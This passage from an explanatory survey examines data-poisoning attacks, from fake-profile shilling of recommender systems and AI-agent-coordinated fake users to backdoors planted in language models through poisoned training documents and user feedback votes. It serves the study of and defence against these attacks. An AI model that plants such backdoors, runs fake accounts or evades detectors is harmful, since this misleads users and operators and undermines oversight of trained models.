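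The first 25 fake users did most of the damage to the user-based system. Raising the number of AverageBots from 25 to 100 increased the prediction shift by only a quarter, perhaps because 25 fakes are already enough to fill a neighbourhood of 20. The small neighbourhood did not cause the weakness, though. When Lam and Riedl repeated some of the tests with 500 neighbours, the system was slightly easier to manipulate, perhaps because all the fakes then fitted in.

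Lam and Riedl also expected attacks to affect recommendation lists differently from predicted ratings, but the evidence was mixed. The two measures usually moved together. In the item-based system, however, 100 RandomBots barely changed the predictions but more than tripled the target films' appearances in the top 40. A RandomBot nuke of the same size, which was meant to make the films appear less often, made them appear over four times as often. They were unsure why.

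### What ordinary accuracy measures miss

An operator who doesn't know which films are under attack can't measure their prediction shift. Engineers commonly instead track the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between predicted and actual ratings on a test set. Lam and Riedl hypothesised that such measures would not reveal an attack.

No attack increased the average error by more than 0.023 points. When 25 AverageBots pushed films in the user-based system, the average error rose by only 0.006, while the predicted ratings for those films rose by more than a point. The target films had about 10,000 of the million genuine ratings, or 1%, so an extra error of one point on each would add only 0.01 to the overall average. Likewise, a federated model's overall accuracy changes little when errors affect only a small share of its inputs.

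Lam and Riedl nevertheless left this hypothesis undecided. Some of these differences, though small, are large enough that researchers would often treat them as real improvements of one algorithm over another, so a careful operator might notice a crude attack. They advised watching for sudden changes in accuracy but not relying on them. The fake users in this experiment would have been easy to find by other means, since each had rated all 3,404 films.

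### Which films were easiest to move

Lam and Riedl also tested whether the number, average and spread of a film's existing ratings affected its vulnerability.

In the user-based system under attack by 100 AverageBots, the number of ratings a film had accounted for 87% of the variation in how much the attack changed its place in the top 40, and films with few ratings gained the most. There was no such relationship in the item-based system. A film's average rating was related to the prediction shift in both systems but not to the change in top-40 places. The spread of its ratings was related to neither measure.

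New films are therefore the obvious targets in a user-based system. They have few ratings, so fake profiles can easily outnumber the genuine users who have rated them, and the films' sellers have the most to gain from promotion. Lam and Riedl suggested giving each new item some initial ratings from critics or trusted volunteers. One long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were already shilling new films there, but Lam and Riedl searched the ratings and found no sign of it.

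### Attacking a system that compares items

To predict Ana's rating of a target film, an item-based system averages her ratings of similar films, weighted by their similarity to the target. Suppose Ana gave film A a 5 and film D a 2. If the target's similarity is 0.2 to A and 0.8 to D, the prediction is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. If the similarities were reversed, it would be 4.4. To raise the prediction, an attacker has to make the target look similar to films Ana likes. This is harder than imitating a person, because every genuine rating of those films also counts toward the similarity.

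Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack for this purpose. Each fake profile gives the highest rating to the target and a few favourites of the intended audience, and the lowest to the filler items. The system subtracts each user's average rating before measuring similarity, so the low ratings pull down the profile's average and leave the target and the favourites further above it. For example, a profile with 100 ratings might give a 5 to the target and five horror films, and a 1 to the other 94 films. Its average is 1.24, so the target and the horror films are each 3.76 above it. To compute the similarity between two films, the system multiplies these differences for each user and sums the results. This profile adds 3.76 × 3.76, or about 14, to the sum for the target and each horror film. A profile from the average attack might rate a horror film 0.4 above its own average and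 the target 1.4 above, which adds only 0.56.

In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues tested the segment attack on MovieLens 100K, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. The attack targeted horror fans, defined as users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Attack sizes ran up to 15%, or about 141 fake profiles. Even at the largest size, the average and bandwagon attacks shifted the item-based system's predictions by no more than 0.6 points. The segment attack shifted predictions for the horror fans by 0.6 points with an attack size of 1%, or about ten profiles.

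The effect on users in general was much weaker, which may suit an attacker. For example, the publisher of a children's fantasy book wants to reach Harry Potter readers and gains little from recommendations to gardeners. The attack also worked on users who had liked any two of the five films, but less well than on those who had liked three. A second test with fans of Harrison Ford's films confirmed the results.

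The segment attack weakens Lam and Riedl's case for item-based systems but doesn't overturn it. A shift of 0.6 points is less than half the 1.4 needed to raise an average film from 3.6 to the top of the scale, and Williams and colleagues found that the same attack shifted the user-based system further. Still, a system's resistance to one attack is weak evidence that it will resist an attack designed for it.

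Williams and colleagues had more success with a system that first sorts users into 30 overlapping groups and then compares Ana with the groups' combined profiles. Under the segment attack, this system's prediction shift stopped growing once the attack size passed 5%, but the item-based system's kept rising. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* found, in theory and in tests, that nearest-neighbour methods can be highly vulnerable, while certain methods that combine ratings linearly are relatively robust.

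### Imitating influential users

The average attack produces profiles that resemble a statistical average more than any real person. Seminario instead imitated "power users", the people whose ratings have the most influence on the recommendations that others receive. He compared three ways of finding them:

- counting how many other users have a person among their nearest neighbours;
- adding up a person's similarity to all other users;
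- counting how many items a person has rated.

Seminario tested attacks on film ratings from MovieLens and music ratings from Yahoo. Some attacks used real power users, whose profiles he altered to promote a target, and others used synthetic profiles with the same statistical characteristics. Power users making up 5% or less of the user base significantly affected predictions and recommendation lists. Profiles modelled on frequent neighbours or prolific raters worked better than those modelled on overall similarity. Prolific raters were also the easiest for an attacker to identify, since this only required counting ratings.

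Five per cent is a larger attack than any that Lam and Riedl tried, so these results do not show that imitating power users reduces the number of profiles an attacker needs. The imitation may mainly help fake profiles avoid detection. A fake user who has rated every film in the catalogue stands out, while one who resembles an enthusiastic customer may not. Removing every suspicious power user would also remove genuine ones, who improve the recommendations for everyone else. Seminario found that reducing power users' influence was a better defence than deleting them.

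He also built a "power item" attack, which fills the fake profiles with influential items and promotes several targets at once. It worked against item-based systems. Later researchers automated the design of fake profiles. For example, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) computes them by optimisation.

### What small datasets do to the percentages

Many of these percentages amount to very few profiles. In MovieLens 100K, 1% is nine or ten, which one person could enter by hand. The next table shows what the same percentages would mean in a service with a million users.

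| Study | Genuine users | Fake profiles | Attack size | Same percentage of a million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl, smallest attack | 7,463 | 25 | 0.33% | 3,350 |
| Lam and Riedl, largest attack | 7,463 | 100 | 1.34% | 13,400 |
| Mobasher and colleagues, 1% | 943 | 9 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Mobasher and colleagues, 15% | 943 | 141 | 15% | 150,000 |

An attacker may not need proportionally more fake profiles in a larger dataset, because each prediction still uses only 20 neighbours. The same percentage can therefore have very different effects in datasets of different sizes. Lam and Riedl's smallest attack, 0.33%, added 25 fakes to compete for each user's 20 neighbour places. In MovieLens 100K, 0.33% is three fakes, which could fill only three of those places. If all neighbours had equal weight, and each fake rated the target item 1.4 points above its own average, the three fakes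 would raise the prediction by about 0.2 points. This assumes that the genuine neighbours they replaced would have given the item their own average rating.

A larger service also has more genuine users who closely resemble Ana, and the fakes have to match her better than those users do. This could raise the number of fakes an attacker needs for a popular film, but it would make little difference for an obscure film that only a handful of people have rated. A percentage measured on 943 people could therefore be too high or too low for a large service.

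MovieLens 100K is also unusual in other ways. It includes only people who rated at least 20 films, so the system has plenty of evidence for finding genuine neighbours. The average film has 59 ratings, while a large shop may have many products with no ratings. Williams and colleagues also gave the attacker an advantage by reporting each attack's results at the number of filler items that produced the largest prediction shift. A real attacker would have to guess that number or find it by trial and error.

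None of these experiments involved getting fake accounts past a site's registration checks, and tests on live sites came later. Seminario noted that researchers had not studied such attacks on real sites, partly because operators are reluctant to discuss them. He called for tests on production-sized datasets with millions of users and items.

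## Do modern recommenders need more fake profiles or fewer?

In most direct comparisons, attacks on modern recommenders need fewer fake profiles. Recommenders now train a model on everyone's ratings, and attackers compute their fake profiles instead of designing them by hand. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) got a product into the top ten recommendations of 40% of users with an attack size of 1%. An attack that some of the same researchers published in 2023 needed 3% to get that result in the same test. The reduction was smaller on other datasets, and some recent attacks with very few profiles reach only a few users.

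### Computing the best fake profiles

The systems that Lam and Riedl attacked compare users or items directly. Matrix factorisation, a common successor, instead learns a short list of numbers, called a vector, for each user and each item. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's vector and the item's vector entry by entry and adds up the results.

Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, give an example with two groups of users, whose vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose the first number stands for comedy and the second for horror. A horror film with the vector (0, 1) scores −1 with the first group and 1 with the second. If fake ratings move the film's vector to (1, 0), the two scores swap, so the attacker wins over the comedy fans but loses the horror fans. Every user's predicted score for the film depends on the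 same item vector, so a fake profile can affect people it doesn't resemble.

Fake ratings move the film's vector less when the film has more genuine ratings. In the simplest case, each vector is a single number and every user's number is 1, so the film's number is its average rating. Five fake 5s raise that average from 3 to 3.4 if 20 genuine users gave the film a 3, but only to 3.01 if 1,000 did.

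The other ratings in a fake profile also matter, because the model learns the fake user's vector from them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, treated all these ratings as unknowns to solve for. If D is the genuine data and P the set of fake profiles, the attacker's problem is to

choose P to maximise G(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises E(θ; D + P)

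Here θ stands for all the user and item vectors, E is the training error, and G is the attacker's gain, such as the number of users who see the target item. The problem has two levels because every change to P also changes the model that training produces. Attackers usually solve it approximately:

1. Start with random fake profiles.
2. Train the model on the genuine and fake data together.
3. Estimate how a small change to each fake rating would affect G after retraining.
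4. Adjust the ratings to increase G, keep them within the allowed scale, and return to step 2.

Li and colleagues did this for two standard factorisation methods, and also made the fake users resemble normal ones. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the recommender. They acknowledged that this assumption seems extreme but argued that it is a good way to find out how much damage a determined attacker could do. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), they considered several versions of G. One maximises the total change in the system's predictions, for an attacker who wants to make it useless. Another maximises the change for chosen items, for an attacker with a product to sell. A third is a weighted mix of the two.

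Later work targeted recommendation lists instead of predicted ratings. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example counted for more. The attack used these estimates to find the users who matter most for a given target item, and it outperformed earlier attacks.

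Few real attackers can inspect the model they want to manipulate. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers can design fake profiles using a substitute model instead. The attack then depends on those profiles also working against the real recommender.

### Ten fake accounts

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, used a substitute model to attack with very few accounts. Their fake users choose both the target item and a "trigger" item that the intended audience is more likely to accept. For example, someone selling an obscure gardening manual to crime readers might pair it with a crime novel. The model learns to associate the two books and starts recommending the manual to people who like such novels. To find a trigger, the attacker tests candidates on the substitute and picks the easiest to promote.

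In a dataset of 21,965 Amazon book customers, ten fake accounts raised the target's top-20 hit ratio from zero to 1.14%, and five raised it to 0.38%. Mao and colleagues report these attacks as 0.1% and 0.05% of users because they count only the half whose data the attacker had. They say earlier attacks typically needed at least 1%, although Lam and Riedl had shifted a user-based system with 0.33%.

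Very few people were affected. The hit ratios in this test are all multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% was probably 12 people in an audience of 1,050, or about one per fake account. The users in that audience had similar tastes. When the audience was a random third of all users, the hit ratio was 0.40%.

IndirectAD's advantage over earlier attacks is uncertain too. In that test with a random audience, a rival attack from 2020 scored zero. In another test, apparently with the same set-up, the rival scored 0.31% and IndirectAD 0.74%. On the MovieLens 1M dataset, where the two budgets amounted to three fake users and one fake user, the effects are hard to distinguish from chance. One recommender's hit ratio without any attack was 6.4% in one set of runs and 7.0% in the other. That difference is larger than the change the attack made in either set.

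### Generated profiles and reviews

Other researchers use generative models to produce fake users that look genuine. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts diffusion, a technique behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic output in small steps. Here the output is a user vector, which the attacker converts into a list of items. The model uses the target item's vector and the vector of a genuine user who chose that item to guide each step. Training also penalises similarity between fake users.

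The attacker in these tests had a quarter of the data and added fake users equal to 1% of the real ones. On MovieLens 1M, about 60 fakes promoted five unpopular films. Against NGCF, a recommender that passes information along chains of users and the items they share, the diffusion attack raised the hit ratio for the top 50 from 0.04% to 0.83%. The best earlier attack reached 0.39% and random profiles reached 0.21%. Qiao and colleagues report a 112.82% improvement over the best earlier attack, which is a gain of less than half a percentage point. On the smaller MovieLens 100K, random profiles sometimes did almost as well as the diffusion attack. Against one recommender, they raised the hit ratio from 2.9% to 3.7%, while the diffusion attack raised it to 3.9%.

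Some recommenders also learn from the text of reviews, so Yang and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write a review for each fake rating, using genuine reviews of similar products as examples. Their attack, RAGAN, also varies the supposed reviewer, who might be a bargain hunter in one review and an expert in another. The table compares RAGAN with the 2023 attack, R-Trojan, whose reviews came from the much weaker GPT-2. It shows top-ten hit ratios for both attacks against DeepCoNN, a recommender that reads reviews.

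| Dataset | Genuine users | Attack | 0.5% fakes | 1% fakes | 3% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon musical instruments | 1,429 | R-Trojan | 12% | 19% | 40% |
| | | RAGAN | 33% | 40% | 56% |
| Amazon car products | 2,928 | R-Trojan | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| | | RAGAN | 18% | 22% | 46% |
| Yelp | 1,599 | R-Trojan | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| | | RAGAN | 8% | 12% | 26% |

Better profiles clearly reduced the number an attacker needed, especially on the musical instruments dataset. But the high hit ratios are probably due largely to the small datasets. The average instrument has 11 reviews, so a 3% attack, or 43 fake users, gives the target about four times as many reviews as a typical product. Against a matrix-factorisation recommender, even random profiles achieved a hit ratio of 26% at that size, compared with 63% for RAGAN. Hit ratios were lower against LightGCN, which also uses chains of shared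 items, at 6% for random profiles and 26% for RAGAN.

### Fake users run by AI agents

People increasingly let AI agents rate products, write reviews and buy things for them. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers could recruit such agents and direct them as a group. In the paper's system, AGAS, a language model coordinates the fake users over 18 rounds. In each round, a fake user either tests how the site responds, rates ordinary items as cover, promotes the target item or does nothing. The coordinator tracks the target's position in its own accounts' recommendations and changes the plan when progress stalls or the site seems to be filtering ratings.

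AGAS needs no training and takes about 24 minutes to get an item into the top ten. On MovieLens 100K with matrix factorisation, it increased an unpopular film's hit ratio for the top ten from 0.18% to 4.0%, while the best earlier attack reached 1.4%. Nguyen and colleagues do not say how many fake users this took. Elsewhere they raised the number from 0.5% to 3% of users, and the hit ratio rose steadily.

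Much of AGAS's lead disappeared when the attacks used the same language model. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.2% and the next-best attack reached 3.5%. The choice of language model made a bigger difference, since AGAS reached only 2.2% with the small model Gemma 2 2B.

### When the recommender is federated

In a typical federated recommender, each user's device keeps the user's ratings and personal vector, and sends the server only updates to the item vectors. An attacker who controls some clients can therefore send updates that shift the target item's vector directly, instead of inventing ratings that might have the same effect. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) describes this as the mainstream approach to poisoning federated recommenders.

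One such attack, PipAttack, makes the target item look popular to the model, because recommenders tend to favour popular items. Qiao and colleagues class it and the similar FedRecAttack as white-box, meaning that they require inside knowledge of the model. By contrast, a fake user who runs the genuine app can only supply false ratings, as in ordinary shilling.

The percentages of malicious clients studied in general federated learning may be a poor guide to recommenders, because few clients have data on any one item. In the Amazon data that Mao and colleagues used, the average book has about eight interactions. If each of the 21,965 customers were a federated client and sent updates only for books they had chosen, ten malicious clients (0.05% of the total) would outnumber the honest clients sending updates for an average book.

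The standard robust rules would not solve this. Taking the median would filter out almost every book, just as it filtered out the attack technique that only three of ten companies had seen. Norm-bounding would still let malicious clients influence the model within the limit. Most of a recommender's inputs are rare, and rare inputs make backdoors easy to plant in other federated models.

### Tests on real sites

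All these experiments were offline. The researchers added fake users to a public dataset, retrained a recommender and measured the results. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker on a real platform would also have to pay for accounts and get past bot and fraud detection.

A few researchers have attacked live sites. Mao and colleagues cite Xing and colleagues (2013), who targeted YouTube, Google and Amazon with cross-site request forgery. In this technique, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in. The false clicks came from real accounts, so the attack needed no fake profiles.

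Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) tested attacks on YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. The attacks exploited lists such as "customers who viewed this item also viewed", which depend on how often people view two items together. In the simplest such list, if the last item shown beside a popular camera has 40 joint views with it, an attacker needs 41 fake joint views to replace that item with a target that has none. One account or browser may be able to make many of these visits. The live tests confirmed that outsiders could manipulate commercial recommenders, but they did not measure what share of fake profiles an attacker would need.

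In *Reverse Attack* (2021), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues collected recommendations from live websites but, for ethical reasons, ran the attack itself only on datasets. They used the recommendations to train a substitute model to learn which items each site treated as similar. On a site like Amazon, an attacker can collect recommendations by following links from one product to the next, but on a site like MovieLens, where recommendations depend on a user's history, the attacker has to create accounts and rate films first. In the dataset tests, the attack worked against all nine algorithms they tried, and did better than rival attacks that knew the algorithm and the training data. This supports the idea that keeping the algorithm and training data secret offers little protection, but it does not test a site's other defences.

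### What detectors catch

Shams and Leith describe several kinds of shilling detector, each with a characteristic weakness:

- Some detectors look for the statistical signature of a known attack, such as an unusual pattern of ratings. They may miss a new attack or a mixture of old ones.
- Others use principal component analysis, a way of summarising data, to find groups of users who are suspiciously alike. They fail when the attacker makes the fake profiles different from one another.
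- A third kind monitors an item's ratings over time. It assumes that the fakes arrive in a short burst, and one such method has been tested only on items with at least 500 ratings.

Shams and Leith's own detector tracks the item's vector. In their MovieLens tests, a new film's vector settled after about 100 genuine ratings. If a later block of ratings moves the vector far from its usual position relative to a group of users, the system leaves that block out of training. This also works when the attacker gives the target a 4 instead of a 5 to look less suspicious. But the detector needs 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each group of users, so it cannot protect new items, which Lam and Riedl found easiest to promote in a user-based system.

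False alarms are a problem even when detection rates are high. Shams and Leith set the principal-component method to flag the most suspicious 10% of users, and it caught over 90% of standard attacks. If only 1% of users are fake, at least nine in ten flagged users are genuine.

The newest attacks seem to evade existing detectors. Nguyen and colleagues tested five detectors using the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged users who are fake. The detectors scored between 0.67 and 0.93 on three earlier attacks but only about 0.3 on AGAS.

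These results may exaggerate how well AGAS hides its fake profiles. The published figures imply that one detector, tested on MovieLens 100K, flagged about 35% of the AGAS fakes and 58% of genuine users. For an earlier agent-based attack, they imply that the same detector flagged only about 5% of genuine users. It is unclear why AGAS would make genuine users look so much more suspicious. The detector's verdicts on AGAS are also still informative, since reversing them would catch about 65% of the fakes, though it would also flag about 42% of genuine users.

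The results for IndirectAD were similar. Mao and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a detector ranks a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. An established detector scored at most 0.22, so reversing its ranking would score at least 0.78. A simple check for unusual pairs of items scored 0.72. The attacker could reduce this to 0.61 by pairing the target and trigger in only 30% of the fake profiles, but that also reduced the hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%.

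The fake profiles that Qiao and colleagues generated were, on average, closer to the centre of the genuine population than genuine users were, and their distances from it varied only a twelfth as much. A detector could therefore look for groups of users who are too average. The evidence that RAGAN's fakes are hard to detect consists of plots in which fake and genuine profiles overlap and a measure of how natural the reviews sound. Yang and colleagues considered existing detectors inadequate because they focus on ratings, but the fake profiles also contain ratings, so those detectors might still have caught some.

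### Limiting each rater's influence

Shams and Leith also mention recommenders that limit the damage from fake ratings instead of trying to identify them. The best-known design is Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami's "influence limiter", which gives each new rater very little influence over predictions at first. When the person receiving a recommendation later rates the item, the system checks whether each earlier rater made the prediction better or worse, and raises or lowers that rater's influence accordingly.

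A fake rater can therefore do only limited damage before its influence runs out. It can gain more influence by rating honestly for a while, but it has to improve the recommendations to do so. If every newcomer starts with 0.1% of full influence, a thousand fake raters together start with as much influence as one fully trusted rater. The operator can set the starting level low enough for the number of fakes it expects, so it does not need to recognise the attack from their profiles.

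However, the system also ignores much of what honest newcomers contribute. Suppose each helpful rating increases a rater's influence by a tenth. A newcomer who starts at 0.1% then needs 73 helpful ratings to reach full influence, and someone who rates only five items never gains much influence. A lower starting level protects against more fakes but makes newcomers wait longer. The method also depends on the recipients' own later ratings, so it is slow to assess raters whose items few other people rate.

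## Does the share of bad contributions matter, or their number?

Both matter, but the share of bad contributions among those about the target usually best predicts how well an attack on a single target works. Twenty fake ratings can be half of an obscure film's ratings but a tiny fraction of a famous film's, however many people use the site. Experiments on language models mostly fit this rule, but they also show that an attacker needs a minimum number of bad examples and that some kinds of clean data make an attack stronger.

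### The share that concerns the target

Suppose a site ranks items by their average rating. If k honest users have given an item ratings with mean μ, and m fake users give it the top rating r_max, the mean rises by

m(r_max − μ) / (k + m)

If 20 of a site's 10,000 contributors are fake, and all 20 give an item the top rating of 5, the effect depends on how many honest ratings the item has. With 20 honest ratings averaging 3, the item's average rises by 20 × 2 / 40, or one point, to 4. With 5,000 honest ratings and the same starting average, it rises by 20 × 2 / 5,020, or 0.008. The fake contributors are 0.2% of all contributors in both cases, but they supply 50% of the obscure item's ratings and 0.4% of the popular item's.

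To supply half of an item's ratings, an attacker needs as many fake users as the item has honest raters. That number equals 0.2% of the site's honest users for the obscure item here and about 50% for the popular one. Growth in the number of users protects an item only if the new users rate it. If the site gains 90,000 honest users and none of them rates the obscure item, the 20 fakes still raise its rating by one point, even though they now make up only 0.02% of contributors. If the new users rate it as often as the old ones did, it will have about 200 honest ratings, and the same 20 fakes will raise its rating by 0.18 points.

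This is probably why Lam and Riedl found films with few ratings easiest to promote in a user-based recommender, and why federated backdoors work best on inputs that few honest clients have. The same arithmetic would apply to a security detector that scores a program by how often it has recorded that program running.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a similar rule for machine learning in general. If even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. The limit varies from one input to the next. Suppose one example in 500 concerns the target. A learner has to see about 500 examples to find a relevant one, so a training set of 10,000 can tolerate at most roughly 20 poisoned examples, which is also the number of honest examples about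 the target.

Researchers had already doubted whether the poisoned percentage was a useful measure. In tests on image classifiers, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that training set size strongly affected how well attacks worked. When the dataset grew or shrank but the poisoned share stayed at 1%, attack success followed no consistent trend.

The local share is easiest to see in systems that look up documents before they answer. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added true but one-sided documents about 210 controversial questions to such a system's knowledge base. The added documents made up an average of 18.9% of those on the same topic. The answers of all four language models tested shifted towards the attacker's side, and the shift grew as that share rose. The paper also cites an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which five malicious texts per question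 had success rates of 90% to 97% in a knowledge base of millions of documents. The model reads only the few documents that rank highest for the question, so the millions of others don't affect its answer.

Some experiments are designed around the local share. *Layer of Truth* (2025) gives a language model extra training on text made up only of true and false versions of chosen facts, and defines the "poison ratio" as the false fraction of that text. A ratio of 50% could be a tiny share of all the text the model has been trained on.

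### Voting on a chatbot's answers

Many chatbots let users approve or reject an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some providers use these votes to retrain the shared model. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who can only type prompts and vote. Such a user cannot write the model's answers, so the attack has to get the model to produce the false answer itself:

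1. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers, one true and one false.
2. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one.
3. The provider mixes these votes with other users' feedback and retrains the model.

The coin flip matters because training on a vote changes the model most when it is about equally likely to give either answer. If the model never gave the false answer, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, upvotes would change little. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, close to the attacker's ideal of one half.

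The main experiment used Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them from the attacker. The false claim was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. Hillel and colleagues asked the retrained model, without any coin flip, to choose between the false claim and a correct statement. It chose the false claim 51% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack, and 65% of the time when the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a wag?". The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

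Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and clean feedback, using false financial headlines such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. With no poisoned feedback, the model chose the false headlines 34% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1%, it chose them 73% of the time. They concluded that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They attribute this to poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while clean feedback mostly concerns other things and so doesn't counteract them.

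That explanation is a version of the local-share argument. The clean feedback came from a general-purpose dataset, and probably little of it concerned the false headlines. The experiment therefore shows that 10,000 votes on other subjects offer little protection, but leaves open what 100 false votes would achieve against 10,000 honest ones on the same headlines.

The attack was much weaker in most tests with open-ended questions. With up to 5,000 pieces of feedback, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about wags and the news. With 10,000 pieces, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers were false. The exception was computer code, where 60% of the programs the model wrote after the standard attack, with 200 poisoned examples, skipped a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model can already do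 is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

The training method mattered too. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but both figures are far below 51% or 65%.

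All the retraining experiments used open models of about seven billion parameters, and commercial systems may have safeguards that these models lack. None of the experiments limited how many votes one user could contribute. If a provider counted at most five votes per user, 100 poisoned votes would take 20 accounts, so the attacker would need a Sybil attack. The provider's account checks would then matter as much as its training method.

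### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best-known evidence that the number matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. As is usual, they trained larger models on more text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it read the trigger.

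The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well on models of every size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest one.

The local share helps explain this result. Honest authors have no reason to write the trigger phrase, so a larger dataset adds no examples of what should normally follow it. The attacker supplies almost all the evidence about the trigger, whether the dataset has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. But the local share doesn't explain why the attacker needs 250 documents instead of one. A neural network learns in small steps and needs enough of them, unlike an average, which changes fully as soon as a new rating arrives. Souly and colleagues found that the attack took more examples when many of them arrived in the same training step, and suspect that a model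 needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

Adding more documents also brings diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. Its belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished chatbots, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. This backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. However, the added clean examples were all harmless requests. The number of harmful requests with a proper refusal always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so half of the harmful requests were always poisoned.

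An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that posting on public discussion pages is a feasible way to do this, but that attackers must account for how much of their text survives web crawling and filtering. If one post in ten survived, an attacker would need 2,500 posts to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

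### When the number is not enough

Anthropic, which took part in the research by Souly and colleagues, says the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with that study, tested a more demanding attack. The researchers trained models from scratch on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when it met a trigger. An attack counted as successful on a task if it worked in at least one of 32 attempts.

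With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at every model size tested. Results with 50,000 documents, using a rare string of characters as the trigger, were erratic:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

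Neither the number nor the share predicts these results. The number is the same in every row, and the highest success rate occurred at the middle share. But each row is a single training run, and repeated runs varied widely. In three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of a larger dataset, the success rate ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. All three rates were lower than the rate in the single run with a tenth as many documents. These experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of number from that of share, though they show that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor.

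The same paper shows that model size also matters. In another set of experiments, models of three sizes each trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, with the same number and share of poisoned documents. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. The average success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

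Souly and colleagues increased model size and dataset size together in their main experiment. They acknowledge that larger models may be easier to poison. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, this could hide an effect of dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text and found similar results, so any effect of dilution over that fourfold range was small.

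Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, did find dilution when they studied how language models memorise text. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions between one and 256 times into datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models of the same size memorised the inserted text less well when trained on the larger dataset. Wei and colleagues had removed matching text from the rest of the data, so the extra 400 billion tokens weakened memorisation without containing competing versions of the passages. This is a problem for a purely local view. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training, perhaps because later learning overwrote it. Reciting a passage word for word may also be easier to disrupt than producing gibberish after a trigger.

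### Clean data that helps the attacker

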